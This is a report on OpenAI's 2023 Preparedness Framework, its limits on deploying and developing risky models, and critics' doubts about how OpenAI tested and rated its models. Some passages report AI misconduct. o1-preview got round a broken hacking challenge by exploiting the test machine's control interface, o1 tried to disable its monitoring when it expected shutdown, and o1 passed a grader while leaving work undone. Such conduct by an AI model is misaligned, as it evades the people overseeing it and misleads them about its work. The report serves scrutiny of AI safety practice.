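# OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework pledge: its limits on deploying and developing risky models, and whether they held

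## What did OpenAI promise in December 2023?

The Preparedness Framework is the policy that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses to decide whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release or keep developing. OpenAI published the first version, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The policy covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people.

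The central pledge in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets two limits. The deployment limit reads: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." "Post-mitigation" means after OpenAI has added safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The development limit allows further development only of models that score "high" or below.

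Tying releases to test results was a fairly new idea at the time. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explained the reasoning in its proposal *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which abilities its protections can handle, tests for them, and stops if a model exceeds them. METR argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who find the fear premature can both accept this, because development halts only where tests find dangerous abilities. The policy also gives a company a selfish reason to finish its safeguards early, since it cannot release its next product without them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky later described creating such "forcing functions" for developers as one of the main goals of the work with METR. Aleksander Mądry gave a more scientific motive in *Statement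 of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), telling a US Senate forum that OpenAI wanted measurements and forecasts of catastrophic risk in place of hypothetical scenarios. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

### Four categories, four levels

OpenAI promised to score every frontier model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers acting, acquiring resources and doing AI research without step-by-step direction. A bad enough score in any one category triggers the limits.

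The CBRN risk levels depend on who gets help and with what. A Low model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gives experts in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, such as tacit knowledge, supplier details or distribution plans. OpenAI considered the danger at this level limited because such experts already have the skills and a reputation to lose.

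A model is High if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or if its help would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a CBRN threat. It is Critical on any of these grounds:

- It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control.
- Its help would let anyone at all create a known threat.
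- Connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat with no human involved.

The other categories follow the same progression.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks, for instance by saving more than half their time | Builds proofs of concept for valuable exploits against well-defended targets unaided, or runs a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software unaided, or devises and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a bare goal |
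| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase | Does open-ended, new machine-learning work on a production codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild with minimal instruction, or escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

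OpenAI called its own estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

### How the limits work

Each category gets two scores, from running the same tests on different versions of the model. The pre-mitigation score is for the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form OpenAI's testers know how to produce. The post-mitigation score is for the model with safeguards on. OpenAI derived what it called safety baselines from these scores.

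OpenAI promised that if a model reached High risk before mitigation, or the company forecast that it would, it would harden its security so that nobody could get around the safeguards by stealing the model. This protection had to be ready by the time the model reached that level. OpenAI was vague about the measures, saying only that this "might require" letting fewer people access the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), running the model only in restricted environments, and making information security a higher priority.

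Under the deployment limit, OpenAI would not release a model rated High before mitigation until mitigations lowered it to Medium. The development limit applied to any model that reached Critical before mitigation, or was on course to. By the time the model reached that level, OpenAI had to have enough mitigations in place to lower it to High. Work that made the model safer could continue in the meantime. At Critical, OpenAI also said it would need dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

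OpenAI can release a model that scores High before mitigation if safeguards bring it down to Medium. If the model still scores High after mitigation, OpenAI may keep training it but cannot release it. As written, the framework would even allow the release of a model that starts at Critical if safeguards lowered it to Medium.

The mitigations OpenAI had in mind included model refusals, removing dangerous material from the training data, and restricting access. OpenAI added, in a parenthesis to the deployment limit, that releasing a model only to trusted parties could count as an effective mitigation. It had said that the post-mitigation score would come from rerunning the tests on the mitigated model. But restricting who can use a model doesn't change the model, so the tests would give the same result, and the lower score would rest on a judgement about the customers.

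The deployment limit also leaves out use inside the company, because a footnote defines deployment as release "for external impact". Akash Wasil, in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, was most concerned about how this exclusion applies to autonomy. A model rated High for autonomy can do real AI research, and OpenAI could use it to work on its own successor without breaching the limit.

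OpenAI's framework includes a worked example in which the Preparedness team, which runs the tests, reports that a newly trained model scores High on persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews such reports, accepts the evidence. OpenAI must then withhold the model from release until it scores Medium, and must secure it against likely thieves, in this case foreign disinformation groups. The Preparedness team proposes mitigations, the advisory group agrees to them, and the chair sends the plan to OpenAI's leadership, with copies to the board. Leadership approves the plan and the board does not intervene. In repeated tests, the model then scores High before mitigation and Medium after it. An outside audit confirms the result ("assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found"), and leadership clears the model for release.

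Everyone in this example agrees at every step, so it doesn't show what happens when the testers and the chief executive disagree about the evidence.

### The supporting promises

A score is only as good as the test behind it, and OpenAI made several promises about the testing. These are easier to check than the limits themselves:

- Testers would try to measure the "worst known case". For the pre-mitigation score they would use tailored prompts and also fine-tune versions of the model (train them further) for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place.
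- They would test before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. The term refers to the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.
- The Preparedness team would keep a "frequently updated" scorecard of both scores in every category. The one in the document was a template with invented results.
- Qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations and the mitigations, either by reproducing results or by reviewing the methods.
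- The Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills, with once a year as the recommended minimum.

SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* particularly praised the promise on compute. It compared the promise with Anthropic's policy, which required tests only at every fourfold increase in compute. SaferAI pointed out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so something comparably important could appear between two of Anthropic's tests.

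Some of the other promises are looser than they first appear. The framework committed OpenAI to keeping a scorecard, but not to publishing it. Audits were to happen as often as the advisory group specified, or when leadership or the board asked for one. The team responsible for this testing had four people on launch day, with plans for 15 to 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*.

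### How binding was the text?

OpenAI worded some parts of the pledge more firmly than others. The limits specify which models "can be deployed" and "can be developed further", and the explanations add "we will not continue with deployment" and "we commit to ensuring". But in the passage on testing mitigations, OpenAI wrote that it was "aiming to keep" post-mitigation risk at Medium or below, which is weaker because a company can miss an aim without breaking a rule. The firm wording appears both in the introduction and in the section that sets out the rules, so the natural reading is that OpenAI made a rule, although it could still cite "aiming" to argue that it had only set a goal.

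The framework leaves much more discretion in how decisions are made. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors receives the documents and may reverse a decision. The board's power was a current issue in December 2023, a month after it had fired and then rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

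The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), welcomed the board's power to overrule leadership because it gave directors an option short of firing the CEO again. But he objected that nobody lower down could stop a release, and compared the arrangement to the Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not veto. He wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board each to have a veto. Wasil wanted the advisory group's chair and the head of Preparedness to have one. A commenter on Wasil's post fairly replied that a veto changes who gets the job, and that a cautious adviser without a veto may be more valuable than a pliable one who has it.

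The limits could also change. OpenAI called the framework a "living document". Any team could propose new wording, with the evidence for and against it, and leadership would decide by the same process it used for everything else. The person who applied the limits could therefore also rewrite them, subject to the board. METR had asked for policies to ensure that changes do not happen "in a rushed or opaque way", and OpenAI did not promise to announce changes before they took effect. METR had also suggested that a developer might reserve the right to carry on if reckless rivals were pressing ahead, provided it said so openly, but the beta framework reserved no such right.

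### Were the thresholds too high?

Early readers in the AI safety community mostly liked the framework's structure. In the forum post *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) called the day it was published "a good day for AI safety". A day later, Stein-Perlman withdrew most of the praise. The structure still seemed sound, but the definitions of High and Critical now seemed so strict that a system might plausibly kill everyone without being rated Critical.

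Mowshowitz came to a similar view after going through each definition. He wrote that the framework had exceeded his expectations, but that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high. In several places he saw little difference between High and Critical. In CBRN, for example, High means helping someone with an introductory biology course and Critical means helping anyone. He guessed that a few billion people could get through such a course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, so a model that reached High would nearly have reached Critical.

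Mowshowitz objected most sharply to the development limit. OpenAI counted mitigations even at the Critical level, so a model could have Critical abilities during training and still pass once safeguards were added. Mowshowitz thought that would be too late, since a model able to break out of the company's systems is dangerous while it is still in training. He wanted OpenAI to stop training a model when continuing might plausibly bring it to Critical.

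OpenAI could keep both limits and still release something quite dangerous, because a model just short of High in every category needed no mitigations before release. Mowshowitz was comfortable with releasing a model that only just reached Medium, but not with releasing every model that fell short of High in internal tests. There is some case for high thresholds, since METR had warned that tests which constantly raise false alarms are a failure too. OpenAI had also labelled the levels provisional.

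### The pledge restated

OpenAI repeated the pledge while it was in force, but not always accurately. In a safety update for the AI summit in Seoul that May, OpenAI (2024) said it would not release a model that "crosses a 'Medium' risk threshold" until safeguards brought the score back to Medium. Read literally, that makes little sense, because a model that crosses the Medium threshold is at Medium, and the beta framework restricted release only from High upward.

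OpenAI next restated the limits in February 2025, before the AI summit in Paris. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* repeated both nearly word for word but qualified them with "Currently". OpenAI also reported that a committee of its board now had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, which supplied part of the veto that critics had said was missing in 2023. It also announced a revised framework for later that year, with changes to the risk thresholds. Readers of the update could tell that the limits might change, but not that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* would replace them within about two months.

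## How did OpenAI rate its models while the pledge was in force?

OpenAI never rated a model above Medium under the beta framework. By its own ratings, it never had a model that the deployment limit would have blocked from release, and none came near the development limit.

| Model | System card | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
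| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings come from system cards, the safety test reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. The cards for GPT-4o and deep research came out after OpenAI had released GPT-4o for text and deep research for Pro subscribers. A model's overall rating is its highest rating in any risk category, so every model in the table is Medium overall. The table ends with GPT-4.5 because new rules governed the next models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* covers the first launch under version 2 of the framework.

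### From test scores to risk levels

OpenAI based its ratings on a review of test results, not on scores alone, according to its *o1 System Card*, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini. The Preparedness team chose certain tests as "indicators" and linked results on them to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results. If a model had crossed an indicator's threshold, or looked close to it, the group analysed the data further before deciding whether the model had reached that level.

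For persuasion, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text just inside Medium and its voice Low. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers, measuring how far each shifted people's opinions on political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they were more persuasive in three cases out of twelve, which was enough for Medium under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. The voice rating was Low because, in a survey of more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion only 78% as much as human recordings did.

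No single test separated Low from Medium. On multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, GPT-4o (Low for CBRN) and the near-final o1-preview with its safeguards on (Medium) both scored 66.7%. But when biologists compared the models' long answers with answers by human experts, they judged o1-preview without safeguards more accurate than the expert in 72% of comparisons, against 52% for GPT-4o.

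Some indicators were expert opinions. For o1, OpenAI (2024) asked nine specialists in nuclear and radiological threats to rate 42 conversations with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They initially rated four conversations High, and further experts lowered all four ratings. When OpenAI (2025) repeated the exercise with o3-mini, eight of 123 conversations started at High and ended lower. For o1, OpenAI described sending a conversation for further review only if its first rating was High or above, so the review could correct an exaggerated danger but not one that the first rating had missed.

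OpenAI also warned in several system cards that its results were a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or better tools might bring out abilities that its testers had not found.

### o1: experts and novices

o1 was OpenAI's main "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI gave it the same ratings as o1-preview: Medium for CBRN and persuasion, Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

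OpenAI rated o1 Low for autonomy after staff checked its test results. The tasks included getting another AI model running on a server, and OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes passed o1's work. Staff who read the records found that o1 had left major parts undone, for instance by installing an easier model than the one the task named.

To test persuasion, OpenAI used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human graders scored replies from o1 and from people, and a typical o1 reply had about an 80 to 90% chance of outscoring a random human one. This is better than the typical human writing that defines the Medium rating. But OpenAI treated scores above the 95th percentile as a sign of clearly superhuman persuasion, and o1 did not reach that level.

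OpenAI rated o1 Medium for CBRN risk after finding that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The rating would have been High if o1 could enable novices to create one, since that would put the threat within reach of far more people. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not do this, because making a biological weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace".

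The test results support the first half of that finding better than the second. Biologists preferred the answers of o1 without safeguards to human experts' answers in 75% of comparisons for accuracy, and in 80% for how easy they were to carry out in a laboratory. Six biologists who used o1 for a week all found that it helped them beyond what the internet offered. But o1 scored well below the median PhD scientist at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. None of these tests involved novices working in a laboratory. OpenAI was still developing practical laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released o1-preview.

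*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a Medium rating did not commit OpenAI to any special safeguards for o1-preview, whereas a High rating would have delayed its release until added safeguards brought the risk back down.

OpenAI set o1's post-mitigation risk levels equal to its pre-mitigation levels "to err on the side of caution", as it had for o1-preview and o1-mini and later did for o3-mini. In effect, the Safety Advisory Group gave the safeguards no credit in the category ratings, even though the released o1 refused every nuclear or radiological prompt that had drawn a Medium or High answer from the unprotected version. OpenAI lowered o1's rating to Low only for that part of CBRN.

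This caution did not stop OpenAI from releasing any Medium model, because the pledge allowed those releases whether or not the safeguards worked. The same practice would have blocked the release of a model rated High, however reliably it refused harmful requests. OpenAI never said whether it would keep to the practice in that case.

### o3-mini: the first Medium for autonomy

o3-mini was a smaller, faster reasoning model that was particularly good at coding. OpenAI rated it Medium for autonomy, mainly because of its results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model receives real software and a description of a fault and has to write the fix.

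The score depended heavily on the tools that testers gave the model. A slightly different version of o3-mini fixed 61% of the faults with OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files, while the launched version fixed only 39% with a public set-up called Agentless. o1 had fixed 48% with Agentless and kept its Low rating. If OpenAI had tested o3-mini only with Agentless, this test would have given it no reason to raise the level.

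A High rating required the ability to do open-ended machine-learning research. When OpenAI asked o3-mini to reproduce code changes that the company's own staff had made, it succeeded at none of them. The model kept trying to use a tool that did not exist, which OpenAI suspected was the cause, so the result is weak evidence about its research ability.

The results for deep research, less than a month later, are better evidence of what OpenAI's models could do. It scored 30 percentage points above o1 on the same test, so the task was clearly within the models' abilities. But it earned a bronze medal or better in only 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions, no more than o1. OpenAI kept its rating at Medium.

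### Deep research: Medium in every category

Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it Medium in all four categories. It was the first model rated Medium in cybersecurity, and no other model in the table came as close to the deployment limit.

OpenAI based its cybersecurity rating on "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles from hacking contests in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text (the "flag"). It counted a challenge as solved if the model found the flag at least once in 12 attempts (10 for GPT-4o).

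| Model | High-school level | College level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research, without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% |

OpenAI changed some of the challenges over this period, so small differences between models mean little, but the jump to deep research is larger. Even without browsing, deep research crossed the indicator threshold for Medium.

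Browsing raised the scores further, largely because the model could look up answers. The challenges were public, and people had posted solutions online. OpenAI found many attempts in which deep research had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in these write-ups. A real target has no published solution, so a score that includes such attempts overstates what the model could do against one.

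To measure the effect, OpenAI discarded the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. Some challenges then had fewer than 12 usable attempts, so OpenAI switched to the success rate of a single attempt, which gives lower figures. On that measure, discarding those attempts cut deep research's score with browsing from 56.8% to 39% at college level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. The high-school score fell only from 62.9% to 59.1%. The adjusted scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, so web access had probably added little real hacking skill.

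OpenAI had already seen a model get round a challenge in 2024, when a version of o1-preview without safeguards faced a target that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the tests, and used it to launch a copy of the target that printed the flag it had to find. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal. OpenAI still rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity.

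The looked-up answers do not undermine deep research's rating, because they could only raise its scores, and OpenAI reported that even the inflated scores fell short of High. But OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as High, so outsiders cannot tell how close 91% and 70% came.

OpenAI also argued that hacking contests differ from real attacks. A contestant gets one well-defined task and a hint, and knows that a weakness exists, while a real attacker has to find and chain several weaknesses without being noticed. This is a fair reason not to conclude from the 91% result that the model could run an attack, but it also makes the contests a poor way to rule that ability out. OpenAI planned to build a realistic practice network to test whole operations.

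### "On the cusp" in biology

Deep research's biology scores were mixed when set against human results. The figures below are for the released version with browsing.

| Test | Deep research | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 55% | 40% (average) |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers on laboratory protocols | Above the baseline | 38.4% (experts) |
| Finding errors in published protocols, open-ended | 28% | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) |
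| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 72% | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) |

The model beat most experts on multiple-choice questions but did much worse than them when it had to work out on its own what had gone wrong. Without safeguards, it scored higher on the virology test, at 62%.

OpenAI rated the model Medium, again because it could help experts. But OpenAI warned that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That ability would warrant a High rating, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that level "in the near future".

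OpenAI's position had changed quickly. In December 2024 it wrote that models "cannot replace" laboratory skills, and in January 2025 that they "cannot yet" do so. By late February it told readers to prepare for a world in which lack of information would be much less of an obstacle to making such weapons.

To support the Medium rating, OpenAI cited experts who had seen the test results and made limited use of the model. They judged that it would not "fully" enable the average novice. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because a model could help novices a good deal without fully enabling them, and OpenAI's warning was about meaningful help.

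### Persuasion and price

Deep research scored in the same 80 to 90% range as earlier models on the Reddit test. OpenAI saw less reason to worry because the model was slow, used a lot of computing power and had tight usage limits, so anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would probably choose something cheaper, faster and less wordy.

This is a sensible forecast of how people would misuse the product in early 2025. But the beta framework defined its persuasion levels by how convincing a model is, and OpenAI could cut the price or raise the usage limits without changing the model. In the same passage, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, since real influence campaigns also depend on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure. It dropped the persuasion category two months later.

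### GPT-4.5

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it rated lower. GPT-4.5 was its largest language model so far but, unlike o1, did not reason at length before answering. In its card, OpenAI (2025) called it "not a frontier model" and said it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests. OpenAI rated it Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for the other two categories. OpenAI's web scorecard, *GPT-4.5 system card*, lists the same ratings, with both limits of the pledge printed beneath them.

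OpenAI published the least evidence for its persuasion rating. It reported two simulated games against GPT-4o. In one, GPT-4.5 posed as a con artist and talked GPT-4o into paying something 57% of the time, often by asking for just two or three dollars. In the other, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word in 72% of games, against 24% for deep research. GPT-4.5 had the best results in both games among the models OpenAI compared. But the beta framework distinguishes Medium from High by comparing the model with a human persuader, which neither game does.

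## What did outsiders find when they checked those ratings?

OpenAI kept to the deployment limit, according to its own published ratings. The critics who examined those ratings questioned whether they could be trusted, given how OpenAI had tested the models, but did not accuse the company of hiding a higher score.

If OpenAI rated a model Low for cybersecurity when it deserved Medium, the error would not have affected the release, because the framework allowed release at either rating. The serious error would be rating a model Medium when it deserved High. From o1-preview onwards, every model OpenAI rated was Medium for CBRN, one step from the limit, so the evidence in that category matters most.

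### Could o1-preview help a novice?

OpenAI kept o1-preview at Medium because it judged that the model could not help novices make a biological weapon. OpenAI had not finished its practical laboratory study, so it used three multiple-choice tests as an early indicator of how well the model would do at laboratory tasks.

The LessWrong post on these tests examined whether each was clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work, and whether the model clearly failed it. OpenAI could rule out a High rating only if both were true, since a model that fails an easier task will presumably fail a harder one.

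| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 74.5% (near-final version), 81% (final version) | About 79%, with internet search |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About two-thirds | No figure published at the time |
| Planning DNA cloning experiments | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software |

On the protocol test, o1-preview did about as well as experts who could search the internet, though the test was probably easier than real laboratory work. OpenAI left this comparison out of its system card, and the post's author took it from the test's creators.

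OpenAI gave no human score for its test of unwritten know-how, so readers could not tell whether o1-preview's score of two-thirds was good or bad. The human baselines that OpenAI published with its deep research tool in February 2025 suggest that o1-preview had already beaten most experts, if the questions had not changed.

The model did fall well short of experts on the cloning test, where random guessing would score 20%. But passing this test may be harder than helping a novice, so a model could fail it and still be useful to one. Each question typically takes a specialist between 10 minutes and an hour, and some biological threats require no cloning at all.

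OpenAI also tested the model alone, but a novice using it could break a problem into parts and ask follow-up questions. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers, novices scored 20 to 30% with the internet and 50 to 70% with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported a score of about zero for GPT-4o alone, though it may have changed the questions or the grading.

The post's author concluded that the published tests could not show whether o1-preview deserved a High rating, and doubted that OpenAI knew either. This seems right. OpenAI argued that a chatbot cannot replace hands-on laboratory experience, which is plausible, but the model had done well on two of the three tests chosen to check that claim.

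### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it reported in the system card that the model solved 13% of college-level hacking challenges and 13% of professional ones, down from 25% and 16% for o1-preview. The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what the company had done to make the model worse.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training finished. Roon said that this checkpoint was worse at following instructions and that the o1 customers received was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

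Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that OpenAI had therefore published safety results for a weaker model than the one it sold. He had found several of the results unbelievable before he learned the explanation. He also could not tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a version that uses more computing power on each answer. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released models, and two days later he had received no substantive reply.

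OpenAI had disclosed part of this. The card described the tested model as "near-final" and warned that the released version's exact scores might differ, so Mowshowitz was wrong to suggest that it gave no notice. But most readers would not expect a "near-final" model to be noticeably worse at following instructions than the released one. OpenAI also wrote that its testing included "a final sweep before model launch", so it may also have tested the released o1, but the results it published came from the near-final model.

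Roon defended the practice by saying that the Preparedness tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off what it can do. That purpose makes the choice of version more important than it would be in an advertisement, because a weak score from an early checkpoint cannot certify that a stronger model is safe.

The complaint came up again in April 2025, when a former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That answer is hard to reconcile with Roon's account of o1, but it is more consistent with deep research, since OpenAI reported testing the "final launched" version of that model.

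### Why a failed test proves little

OpenAI gave several outside groups access to o1 before release. One of them, METR, ran o1 as an agent on long tasks in a simulated computer environment. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, not the released model as Mowshowitz had guessed.

METR's results depended heavily on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by having o1 choose among six options at each step. o1 then performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. It also beat the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though METR ran Claude on the simple scaffold.

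Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were likely spurious, meaning that the model failed for reasons such as misusing the tools, not because the task was beyond it. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had trained o1 to use, which may have caused some of these failures. A METR researcher later cautioned that the group defines "spurious" broadly, and estimated that a little effort would fix only about half of such failures in earlier models. If the same held for o1, that would still be roughly a third of all its failures.

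METR therefore would not treat its result as an upper limit on o1's capabilities. It had likewise written that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini.

A model that completes a dangerous task once can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used the wrong prompt or a broken tool. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's real ability. A score above a limit shows that the model is over it, but a model that scores below the limit could be on either side.

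OpenAI acknowledged in its system cards that its scores were lower bounds, yet used them to conclude that models were below High. That conclusion assumes that nobody will get much more out of the model after release than OpenAI's testers did before. Testers can make this assumption more plausible by using advantages that customers lack, such as a model that never refuses or one with extra training for the task. But they cannot try everything, and customers have far more time to experiment.

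The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, also tested o1 before its release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 performed largely on a par with earlier models, including o1-preview:

| Test | o1 | Best earlier model tested |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 48% | 49% |
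| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |

The lead in the first row came partly from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. In biology, the US institute found that o1 performed comparably to the best earlier models on multiple-choice research questions and improved when given specialist software.

These results fit OpenAI's decision to give o1 the same ratings as o1-preview. But the version of o1 that the institutes tested made errors in calling tools and formatting its output, and they warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. They compared the models with each other, not with OpenAI's thresholds. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called the findings a "partial assessment" of the model's capabilities.

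Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, tested o1 for "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of a goal that its developers or users do not share. When Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and led it to expect a shutdown, the model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs. Apollo thought a catastrophe unlikely because o1 did not seem a capable enough agent, but it had not designed its tests to measure that ability, and METR had been unable to put an upper limit on it.

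### How long did the tests take?

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The Post's report drew on three people familiar with the events, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week*. One of them told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

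A member of the Preparedness team gave a milder account in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* (2024), saying the team had been short of time and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". The Safety Advisory Group also had limited time to study the results. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners", and that it had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work.

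Both sides could be right about GPT-4o, since a team can complete every required test in a week and still do the work badly. The stakes were also fairly low, given that most of the model's ratings were Low.

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 (summarised in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). A current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

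OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation works well for question sets that a computer can grade, but it helps less with the work METR found most productive, which was watching a model fail and adjusting the tools until it stopped failing. OpenAI's own study of o1, in which six biologists used the model for a week, would have taken up the whole testing period that City AM described.

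These reports do not establish a breach. OpenAI had not promised any minimum testing time, and GPT-4 came out before the framework existed. The 2025 report was mainly about o3, which OpenAI tested while the pledge was in force but launched under version 2 of the framework. Short testing does make a low score less informative.

### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders could check a rating only after OpenAI published it, and OpenAI sometimes did so when people were already using the model. For example, it launched GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish the system card until August.

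Deep research is the more important case because of its new Medium rating for cybersecurity. Willison (2025) noted that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan had used it for weeks before the card appeared on 25 February 2025, the day OpenAI extended access to the $20 plan. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed its Preparedness tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch and had done more testing since. If so, it followed its internal procedure, but during those weeks nobody outside OpenAI could see the new rating or the evidence for it.

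OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. It had said the same of GPT-4.5 in February but still published a card for that model. While reporting *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest model release*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI about the missing card, and a spokesperson pointed to passages in version 2 of the framework. OpenAI published version 2 the day after it released GPT-4.1, so those passages could not have governed the release. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would focus safety testing on models more powerful than the industry's best.

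SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and put it through more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. These results don't show whether GPT-4.1 met the deployment limit, which concerned catastrophic risks. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, so outsiders had no published test results with which to judge it against that limit.

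OpenAI's public version of the promised scorecard for deep research showed only one rating in each category. Without separate scores from before and after mitigation, readers could not tell from it how much difference the safeguards made.

### Did OpenAI test fine-tuned models?

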